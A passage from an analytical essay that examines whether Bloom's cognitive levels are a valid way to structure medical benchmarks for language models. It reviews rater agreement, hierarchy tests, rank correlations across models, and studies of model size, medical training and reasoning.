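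These figures don't show that the dentists could have sorted the questions into levels. A dentist who gives a question labelled "applying" 4 out of 5 might have called it "understanding" without the label. The ratings are still a useful check on the models. Questions meant to test remembering had a median score of 5 for every model, but those meant to test analysis had a median of 3.5 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o also generated a question about which structure a surgeon should prioritise when repairing a broken cheekbone. It was meant to test evaluating or creating, and the dentists gave it 3. A benchmark designer who uses a model to write higher-level questions should therefore have people check them.

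Researchers have also begun to use models as raters. In February 2026, a team asked four models to label 200 Turkish dental exam questions, using a *Standardised LLM Classification Prompt* that told them to label conservatively and not to force questions into higher levels. Instructions like these can increase agreement simply because the models assign every doubtful question to the lower level. The models would then agree because they followed the same rule, which would not show that the rule was right.

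### The level depends on the examinee

Raters could agree perfectly on a question's level and still not know how a particular examinee arrives at the answer. In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*, Bloom describes two students who solve the same algebra problem. One remembers the solution from class, while the other reasons it out from general principles. Their answers look identical, and an examiner can distinguish them only by finding out what each student has seen before.

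A teacher can change a question's level without changing its wording. In the study of 940 biology items, the researchers give the example of a graph that students must analyse. If the teacher has handed out a study guide listing the accepted analyses, students only have to remember them. The researchers did not know what each class had covered, so they labelled each item from its text alone. The label therefore describes what someone new to the question would have to do to answer it.

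Teachers usually have a rough idea of what their students have seen, but outsiders rarely know what is in a language model's training data, which covers much of the public web. The data may include the exact vignette of the young woman with appendicitis, hundreds of similar cases, or only a textbook chapter on appendicitis. The vignette could therefore test recall in one model, application in another, or something in between.

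Examiners can reduce the problem by writing new questions or by changing a familiar case so that the remembered answer no longer fits. In the appendicitis case, they could make the pregnancy test positive. A model that still answers "appendicitis" without considering a pregnancy outside the womb may be matching the case to ones it has seen. A new case may still not require reasoning, because a model that has read enough cases of appendicitis may recognise the pattern immediately, much as an experienced doctor would.

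### Does each level require the one below?

Bloom distinguishes a classification, which only has to be useful, from a taxonomy, whose order must match a real order in the world. A librarian who sorts books into fiction and nonfiction, without ranking one above the other, is making a classification. In Bloom's taxonomy, the simplest tasks require behaviour A, the next require A and B, and the next A, B and C.

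If the levels build on one another, people should answer higher-level questions correctly less often. They should also do well on simple questions and badly on complex ones more often than the reverse. Bloom and his colleagues found both patterns in their university's examinations, though they called their evidence "not entirely satisfactory".

Neither pattern is a strong test. Suppose that 90% of students pass a recall test, 60% pass an application test, and the two results are independent. Then 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of students pass only the recall test, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% pass only the application test. The first group is six times as large as the second, although neither skill depends on the other. If application required recall, the second group should contain only students who made lucky guesses or careless mistakes.

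Questions at higher levels aren't always harder, either. In the medical school exam, students averaged 73.0% on questions that required remembering, 70.1% on those that required understanding and 73.8% on those that required applying, though the last group had only four questions. Scores varied far more between questions at the same level than between levels, with a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points within each level.

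The following year's exam was open-book, which allows a rough check on the labels. If recall questions mainly test memory, access to books should raise scores much more on those questions than on the others. The average rose by 16 points on recall questions and by 14 on the rest. This weakly suggests that the recall questions did not depend on memory much more than the others did, but the two exams used different questions, and high scores leave less room to improve.

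#### What the correlations should look like

Correlations between scores on different levels provide a better test. If the levels form a chain, recall affects multi-step decision-making only through application. The correlation between recall and decision-making should then equal the correlation between recall and application multiplied by the correlation between application and decision-making. If a single general ability explains the scores instead, distant levels can correlate as strongly as neighbouring ones. The table shows an invented example.

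| Levels compared | Chain | One general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and application | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Application and multi-step decision-making | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recall and multi-step decision-making | 0.49 | 0.70 |

A chain also implies that, among people with the same application score, those with better recall should do no better at multi-step decisions.

In *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, Madaus and colleagues (1973) tested whether Bloom's original six levels build on one another in a chain. They used regression to estimate how strongly neighbouring levels, and levels further apart, were linked. When they added a measure of general ability, they found that both kinds of link depended heavily on it. Much of the apparent link between levels could therefore reflect only that able students do well on most tests. However, tests of general ability also require memory and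 reasoning, so adjusting for them may remove some of the real connection between levels.

*Probing Internal Assumptions of the Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* summarises several other attempts. Kropp and colleagues (1966) found that the top two levels, synthesis and evaluation, seemed to be in the wrong order. Seddon (1978) and Hill and McGaw (1981) found that knowledge might not belong to the same structure as the other levels. Hill and McGaw also found a direct link between comprehension and analysis that skipped application, which should not happen if each level builds only on the one below it.

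The finding about knowledge matters most for medical benchmarks, because application is supposed to build on recall. Knowledge may be better understood as material that people use at every level. The 2001 revision moved toward this view by separating types of knowledge from kinds of thinking. Krathwohl attributes the revision's looser hierarchy to the greater weight given to how teachers use words such as "understand", while the biology study presents it as a response to the test results. Krathwohl expected the new order to have about as much empirical support as the original, whose support was limited.

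Even though knowledge and thinking were classified separately, certain types of knowledge tended to appear with certain kinds of thinking across the 940 biology items. This may reflect how teachers write questions more than how students think, but it means that a test of "higher" thinking often also tests a different type of knowledge.

#### Dependence in medicine

Application questions depend on knowledge in a general way, since nobody can choose a treatment for appendicitis without knowing something about it. But someone who fails a particular recall question may still answer a related application question correctly, just as a doctor may have forgotten the name of a rule and still follow it.

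The uneven stage scores on Med Evidence Bench suggest that language models could show the same pattern. If applying a rule requires recalling it, a model that fails to state the rule should almost never apply it correctly to a patient.

In whole-case simulations, later decisions depend on earlier ones, such as whether to order a pregnancy test, because of how the case unfolds. This dependence would exist even if recall, application and multi-step decision-making were unrelated abilities, though it is easy to confuse with one skill building on another.

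### Where models make their mistakes

Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT's Mastery of Bloom's Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions*, used the taxonomy to label a model's mistakes instead of the questions. In March 2023 they gave 307 multiple-choice questions from a German medical school to GPT-4, which answered 92.5% correctly with a long prompt and 90.6% with a short one. Two researchers then read its explanations for the wrong answers and sorted 68 reasoning errors into Bloom's levels: 29 under remembering, 23 under understanding, 15 under applying and one under evaluating.

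These counts are not error rates, so they don't show that GPT-4 was worst at remembering. Every exam question requires some memory, but only some require the examinee to apply a concept to a new situation, so GPT-4 had more opportunities to fail at remembering. The two prompts together produced only 52 wrong answers, so some answers must have contributed more than one error. The same question could also be counted once under each prompt.

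One example shows how uncertain the labels are. GPT-4 diagnosed somatization disorder in a man who had had physical complaints without an organic cause for ten months, but the diagnosis requires symptoms for at least two years. GPT-4's explanation did not mention the two-year rule. Herrmann-Werner and colleagues, who labelled what the explanations contained, classed the error as a failure to remember. But an explanation may leave out something the model could have recalled, so GPT-4 may have been able to state the rule and failed to check it against the man's ten months, which would be a failure of application. Asking GPT-4 how long the symptoms must last would have helped to distinguish the two.

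A simpler explanation for GPT-4's errors is that it tended to miss the questions that students found harder, whatever their level. With the long prompt, the median share of students who answered correctly was 90% for the questions GPT-4 got right and 70.5% for those it missed.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, looked beyond medicine and mapped the most widely used language-model benchmarks to Bloom's levels. They found large gaps in the skills the benchmarks covered, and they found that models generally did better at the lower levels. This second finding is compatible with the study of GPT-4, since a model can score highest on recall tasks and still make most of its exam mistakes by missing a fact.

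Comparing scores across benchmarks has the same weaknesses in general tests as in medical ones. The finding about gaps in coverage is more reliable because it depends on the labels, not the scores, so results from newer models cannot overturn it. If benchmarks rarely test a skill, good results on them reveal little about that skill.

### Other ways to sort medical tests

A hospital choosing software may care more about which tasks the software can do than about the kind of thinking they require. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents 37 benchmarks sorted by clinical task. Its five categories are clinical decision support, clinical note generation, patient communication, medical research, and administration. These divide into 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, such as writing a visit note or assigning billing codes.

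When 29 clinicians matched an early list of subcategories to these five categories, they were right 96.7% of the time. The names made this much easier, since "documenting patient visits" clearly belongs under note generation. The clinicians also sorted kinds of work, not individual test questions, so their result can't be compared with a kappa for exam labels. Still, doctors seem to find these categories much easier to use than teachers find Bloom's. People can observe which task a doctor is doing, but they have to infer what kind of thinking it takes.

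The nine models in the study, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored 0.76 to 0.89 on patient communication but 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Someone using a cognitive ladder would not have predicted this gap. Assigning billing codes was among the tasks that models did worst, though many people would place it well below explaining a treatment to a worried patient. Marking may explain part of the difference, because other language models graded much of the free text, while tasks such as billing have fixed answers.

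Sorting questions by task can hide differences in the thinking they require. MedHELM puts MedQA and MedMCQA in the same subcategory, clinical knowledge support, although most MedQA questions describe a patient and most MedMCQA questions test recall. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories contain only one benchmark, so a low score in one of them may reflect the benchmark more than the task.

#### Autonomy

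*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts tests into four levels by what the system is allowed to do. At the first level, the system only gives general information. At the second, it organises and summarises records. At the third, it recommends decisions about a patient, and at the fourth, it plans and prepares actions under human supervision. The table gives the paper's example for each level and adds where that example would probably fall in the other two schemes.

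| Task | Autonomy level | MedHELM category | Cognitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what an MRI scan is | Inform | Patient communication | Recall |
| Extract the medication list from a discharge note | Transform information | Clinical note generation | Application, but with little medical knowledge |
| Judge from a summary whether an MRI is appropriate | Support decisions | Clinical decision support | Application |
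| Assemble earlier results and draft an order for a doctor to sign | Act under supervision | Administration | Depends on who decided to order the scan |

Autonomy levels show the consequences of an error. If a system that only answers general questions gives the wrong dose of a drug, a doctor or pharmacist may still notice. The same recall error is more dangerous in an agent that drafts the prescription, because a busy doctor may sign it. Ye and colleagues argue that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below, so an agent can still invent facts and misread records. This only requires that the more autonomous system also do the simpler tasks, whereas Bloom's hierarchy requires a system to master one skill before it can learn another.

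More autonomy does not always require harder thinking. Drafting the order for a scan the doctor has already chosen is routine. Explaining in general terms why two drug trials reached opposite results takes careful analysis, even though nobody acts on the answer. Ye and colleagues place MedQA at the two lowest levels and describe such exams as cheap tests of factual breadth. But many MedQA questions ask for the best next step for a particular patient, which takes much the same thinking as judging whether an MRI is appropriate.

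#### Professional competency

Medical educators also organise assessment by competency, meaning the combined knowledge, skill and behaviour that a part of the job requires. To take a history, for example, a doctor needs to know which questions matter, but also has to listen, use plain language and notice when a patient is holding something back. Li and colleagues' general practice benchmark scores such skills, but they have no obvious place in a hierarchy of cognitive levels.

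Competence is hard to test with written questions. In *Knowledge, application and how about competence?*, four reviewers sorted multiple-choice questions for dental students into recall, application and competence, and reported 81% agreement. This scheme treats competence as a level above application. However, picking the right option in a difficult case shows good judgement only on paper, because no one has observed the student treating a patient.

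Competency scores can also be too broad to guide improvements. A model may do badly at history-taking because it lacks knowledge of which symptoms matter, or because it fails to apply that knowledge when questioning a particular patient. Labeling test questions as recall or application would help distinguish these problems.

A benchmark can use more than one set of labels. Among billing questions, for example, one group could name a diagnosis and ask for its code, and another could supply a patient's notes and ask for the same code. Both groups would be labeled administration. A model that failed only the second group would be able to recall the codes but have trouble finding the diagnosis in the notes, while a model that failed both might only need a list of codes.

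## Do scores at the three levels carry separate information?

A benchmark for each level is worth building only if scores at the other levels don't predict its scores. A lower average at a higher level doesn't show that the scores are unpredictable. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on recall, and 60%, 50% and 40% on application. The application questions are harder, but each model's application score is its recall score minus 30 points.

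If the application scores were 40%, 60% and 50% instead, the average would be the same, but the model with the best recall would be the worst at application. A hospital that chose by recall would pick the wrong model, so a difference in ranking between the two levels is a reason to test both.

Scores at different levels carry separate information if they respond differently to training. For example, if extra training raises a model's recall score but lowers its score on whole cases, a developer who measures only recall will think the training worked.

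### Ranking the strongest models

Zhou and colleagues published scores for every model they tested on MultiCogEval, so the rankings at different levels can be compared. The table shows the nine models that scored above 60% at the lowest level, with their chance-corrected accuracy at that level and their full-path accuracy at the highest. Meditron3 and Med42-v2 are versions of Llama 3 with extra medical training.

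| Model | Lowest level | Rank | Highest level | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.1% | 1 | 26.5% | 1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 2 | 15.1% | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 3 | 19.4% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 4 | 19.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Meditron3-70B | 65.6% | 5 | 10.4% | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8% | 6 | 16.1% | 5 | 1 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 64.3% | 7 | 12.4% | 8 | 1 |
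| Qwen2-72B | 63.2% | 8 | 15.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.3% | 9 | 17.8% | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models it is

1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences here add up to 74, so the correlation is 1 − 444/720 = 0.38. In the clearest reversal, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 9 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 at the lowest level and 22 points higher at the middle level, but 4 points lower at the highest.

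A correlation from nine models is very uncertain. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, and leaving out o3-mini raises the correlation to 0.60. Five of the nine models are within 3.4 points of each other at the lowest level, so much of the ranking depends on small differences.

The scoring formula, which penalises a model for ordering few tests, may also have caused some of the reversals. Zhou and colleagues give separate diagnosis rates for only six models, and o3-mini is not among them. Those six rank in the same order on diagnosis as on the exam questions, except that Llama 3 70B and Phi-4, whose diagnosis rates are about one point apart, swap places. o3-mini may have diagnosed patients well but ordered fewer tests than the hospital did.

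Scores at the middle level agree more closely with scores at the lowest level (0.70) than with those at the highest (0.43). This could be because each level builds on the one below, but it could also be because the middle level reuses the questions from the lowest.

### How weak models raise the correlation

Across all 36 models that have a score at the highest level, the correlation is 0.82 instead of 0.38. The larger group includes models such as Gemma-2B, which scored 11% at the lowest level and under 1% at the highest. Weak models like this one score poorly at every level, which raises the correlation.

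If ten doctors and ten schoolchildren took a written exam and a ward assessment, every doctor would beat every child on both. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores across all twenty people would be 0.75, even if exam scores did not predict ward scores within either group.

Among strong models, a narrower range of scores has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation. Scores at the lowest level are less than half as spread out among the top nine models as among all 36, which alone would reduce a correlation of 0.82 to around 0.5. The observed 0.38 is not far below this, so it is only weak evidence that scores are related differently in strong models than in weak ones. The low correlation still matters to a hospital, because it will be choosing among strong models and can't rely on exam scores to rank them.

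Current models show the same effect more clearly. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 patient encounters written by clinicians. In each encounter, the model questions a simulated patient, uses tools to look up records or order tests, and enters a diagnosis. The clinicians also listed the tools each case requires, typically five, and a model gets credit for a case only if it uses all of them.

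Among the 18 models in the main results, diagnostic accuracy and tool use have a rank correlation of about 0.5. Among the 13 that diagnosed more than 75% of cases correctly, the correlation is about −0.3, though with so few models the true value could easily be zero. Comparisons between individual models are more convincing evidence that the two scores carry separate information. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 both diagnosed 87.4% of cases correctly, but GPT-6 Astra used all the required tools in 39.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 24.0%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

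This is better evidence of separate information than the MultiCogEval rankings, because both scores come from the same encounters. Choosing investigations is part of multi-step decision-making, and a diagnosis score hides large differences in it. However, some required steps may be less important than others, and a model that skips one of five loses as much credit as one that skips all five.

### Exam scores and clinical tasks

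On Med Evidence Bench, Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.19 between scores on written scenarios and on laboratory reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the scenarios and first on the reports, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.35.

Correlations with the guideline questions, which test recall, are even less useful. Every system answered nearly all of them correctly, so one or two questions can move a system several places in the ranking. These scores therefore can't establish whether recall predicts performance at the other levels.

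Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies with the models' scores on standard question sets. MedQA scores were the best predictor of the evaluation results, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. MedQA's average correlation with other medical question sets was higher, at 0.81. They conclude that question sets predict real-world clinical performance only moderately well.

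Much of what was counted as clinical performance was performance on other exams. Two-thirds of the evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and many of the questions came from quizzes or board examinations. MedQA scores predicted results on board-style questions much better than results on vignettes or patients' common questions. They were also weaker predictors of performance in communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from text. If more of the studies had tested such tasks, the average would probably have been lower.

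However, the gap between 0.59 and 0.81 exaggerates how differently the two kinds of test rank models. Kim and Yoon calculated the clinical correlations within each task, using only 3.6 models per task on average, and rank correlations from such small groups tend to be too low. If scores follow a bell curve and the true rank correlation is 0.8, the measured correlation in groups of three or four averages only about 0.65. This effect could account for more than half of the gap. They also had to estimate about 42% of the medical question-set scores because nobody had published them.

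### One general ability?

The strongest argument against separate benchmarks is that a single general ability may explain most differences between models. Psychologists have made a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this idea to language models. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Across 19 models and five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, one combination accounted for 90% of the variation. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

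Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%. On four of the tests, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models began to appear. This could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later group has only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

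Larger samples give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66%. Model size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor, so the factor doesn't simply measure size.

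In *LiveMedBench* (2026), models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine correlate above 0.9 with one another, while scores in pathology and radiation oncology are less closely related to the rest. This is a reason to doubt that every specialty needs its own ranking, but it does not settle whether recall predicts decision-making, because the comparison is between specialties rather than cognitive levels.

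Even with a strong general factor, models' scores can still differ in useful ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts its benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern: strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which is common in Anthropic's Claude models. That weakness would matter to someone buying a model to read scans, even if it accounts for little of the total variation in scores.

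Correlations alone are unlikely to show whether scores at the three levels carry separate information, because the models in any group differ in age, size and training at once. Comparing a model before and after one change is a more direct test. If all the scores depend on a single ability, improving it should raise them together.

### Size, medical training and reasoning

MultiCogEval includes several such comparisons. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for pairs of related models.

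| Change | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger model** | | | |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | +24 | +28 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | +21 | +19 | +7 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | +12 | +12 | +6 |
| **Medical training** | | | |
| Llama 3 8B to Med42-v2-8B | +9 | +15 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B to Meditron3-8B | +5 | +7 | −3 |
| Llama 3 70B to Med42-v2-70B | +2 | +4 | −5 |
| Llama 3 70B to Meditron3-70B | +3 | −1 | −7 |
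| **Reasoning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | +10 | +23 | +7 |
| GPT-4o mini to o3-mini | +22 | +27 | +1 |

#### Size

Zhou and colleagues conclude that model size matters more at higher levels, but this depends on their use of a logarithmic scale, which compares scores by ratio. The larger Qwen2.5 model scored 1.5 times as much as the smaller one at the lowest level and 1.7 times as much at the middle level, but its lead in percentage points was slightly smaller at the middle level.

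The larger Llama 3's lead over the small version grew in points only because the small version did so badly at checking Alice's answer. Without that task, the middle-level gain would be 15 points, well below the 24 at the lowest level. Larger models did better at every level, as we would expect if a general ability affected scores at all three.

#### Medical training

The results for medical training are much harder to explain if all three levels measure a single ability. All eight medical models scored higher at the lowest level than the models they were built from, but seven of the eight scored lower at the highest level. Zhou and colleagues infer that medical training strengthens knowledge and its application but does little to improve performance on realistic cases.

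The middle-level gains are less impressive than they look. About 11 of the 15 points Med42-v2-8B gained come from the Alice task, so the main change may be that its answers no longer agree with her.

Losses at the highest level could have a non-medical cause. For that level, Zhou and colleagues used versions of the general models that had been trained to follow instructions, since the task involves several rounds of requests. Extra medical training may have weakened the medical models' ability to follow instructions. It almost certainly did so in Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama3-8B, the two medical models that scored near zero. The other medical models may have had a milder form of the same problem, or may have ordered fewer tests. Zhou and colleagues do not report enough about these models' answers to tell.

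In newer models, medical training does not always help exam scores at the expense of more realistic tasks. On the Medmarks tasks with checkable answers, Warner and colleagues found that Google's MedGemma models beat the general Gemma models they came from. Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than the general Qwen3 model it came from on checkable tasks (a win rate of 0.598 against 0.603) but better on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). However, language models marked the open-ended answers and may have given Baichuan-M3 higher marks for its style.

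#### Reasoning

Reasoning models gained the most points at the middle level, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that longer reasoning is especially useful for complex problems. But DeepSeek-V3 had much more room to improve at that level. DeepSeek-R1 gained nearly the same share of the points that DeepSeek-V3 had missed at the lowest level (35%) and the middle level (40%). By this measure, o3-mini improved less at the middle level (43%) than at the lowest (54%).

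More than half of DeepSeek-R1's middle-level gain also comes from answer existence judgment, DeepSeek-V3's worst task. Models that reason at length may be better at rejecting every option on a list, which is useful but differs from applying medical knowledge.

At the highest level, DeepSeek-R1 gained 9% of the missing points and o3-mini gained less than 2%. A developer who had seen only o3-mini's exam scores would have expected a much larger gain. The full-path formula probably understates both gains, because a model that reasons more about a diagnosis still gets no points for tests it did not order.

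### Textbooks or patients

The medical models in MultiCogEval came from different developers, who used different data and methods. In *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues controlled for this by training the same two models on equal amounts of text. One version of each model learned from textbook-like material, which explains medicine without describing a patient. Another learned from exam questions about patients and from records of hospital stays that showed, at each stage, only what doctors knew at that point.

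The table shows some of the results, along with scores for the ordinary chat versions of the same models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Model and test | Before training | Textbook-like data | Patient-based data | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| MedMCQA, no patient described | 55.8% | 68.6% | 67.6% | Not given |
| MedMCQA, patient described | 59.6% | 67.2% | 71.6% | Not given |
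| Main diagnosis from records | 72% | 76% | 83% | 75% |
| Where the patient goes after discharge | 15% | 26% | 52% | 43% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| MedMCQA, no patient described | 69.4% | 73.0% | 72.6% | Not given |
| MedMCQA, patient described | 68.0% | 69.2% | 72.2% | Not given |
| Main diagnosis from records | 56% | 55% | 72% | 62% |
| Where the patient goes after discharge | 16% | 31% | 57% | 44% |

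Training on patient-based data helped with both kinds of task. It was almost as good as training on textbook-like data for questions that describe no patient, and much better for hospital records. Textbook-like data mainly improved scores on knowledge questions. There were exceptions. For example, Llama's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, fell from 75.0% to 71.8% after training on patient-based data.

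A developer who tested only knowledge questions would see hardly any difference between the two kinds of training data, and could choose the one that improves work with records much less. A finding like this would justify a separate test.

The size of the advantage on records is less certain. The patient-based training data came partly from the same hospital database as the test and covered similar tasks, so the models had practised with the same kinds of document and answer. The chat versions, which did not have this training, also predicted where patients would go after discharge far better than the untrained models did. Qwen's chat version gained 28 points, compared with 37 for the version trained on patient-based data, so most of the improvement on this task may come from learning to answer in the expected way.

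On diagnosis, the chat versions achieved only about a third of the gain from patient-based data, so general instruction-following explains less of that gain. The diagnosis scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 cases and a margin of error of 7 to 10 points.

Fan and colleagues also asked two versions of Qwen about the same diseases in two directions, which avoids some of these problems. When asked for a disease's symptoms, the version trained on textbook-like data scored 64.7% and the one trained on patient-based data scored 57.7%. When asked to name the disease from typical symptoms, they scored 30.2% and 35.1%, respectively. Each version did better in the direction it was trained on. The difference on diagnosis is small enough to be chance, but a similar one appeared when the symptoms were atypical. If the pattern holds up, it would be hard to explain by general ability,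 because neither version was better in both directions.

### Failures to follow instructions

In a whole-case simulation, trouble with the software or with a long exchange can look like a separate medical weakness.

Fang and colleagues gave models a complete intake summary and asked for a diagnosis, then had them work up the same patients in conversation. GPT-5.4's lead over DeepSeek-v4-pro grew from 3 points with the summary to 51 in conversation. From the summary, GPT-5.4 was right 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek-v4-pro 63.9%. In conversation, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 80.2%, perhaps because it could also see test results, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's fell to 29.4%.

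DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics that clinicians considered essential, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, so poor questioning does not explain its fall. It rarely used all the required tools, but GPT-4o rarely did either and still diagnosed 66.4% of the cases. DeepSeek-v4-pro may have run out of turns or had trouble recording its diagnosis, though Fang and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

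Training can reduce such problems without adding much medical knowledge. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 successful encounters conducted by stronger models and tested it on 50 new cases. The share of cases in which it used all the required tools rose from 3% to 33%, and its coverage of essential questions rose from 40% to 78%. Diagnostic accuracy rose less, from 26% to 39%. The model probably learned more about conducting an encounter than about interpreting one. After further training, it passed one case despite writing garbled sentences to the patient.

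Multiple-choice scores have a milder version of the same problem. In early tests, Warner and colleagues found that their software marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting, especially answers from small models and medical models. They rewrote the marking program to accept an option's letter, its full text, or both. Without that change, they might have mistaken a medical model's formatting errors for a loss of knowledge.

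A hospital has reason to avoid a model that can't record a diagnosis, whatever the cause. But the developer needs to know whether to train it further in medicine or fix how it uses the software. Researchers could find out with a short control test that uses the same software but requires no medical judgement. For example, they could tell the model to ask the patient's age, order a white-cell count and a pregnancy test, and record "appendicitis" as the diagnosis. If it can't carry out those instructions, its low score on real cases is not evidence of poor clinical reasoning.
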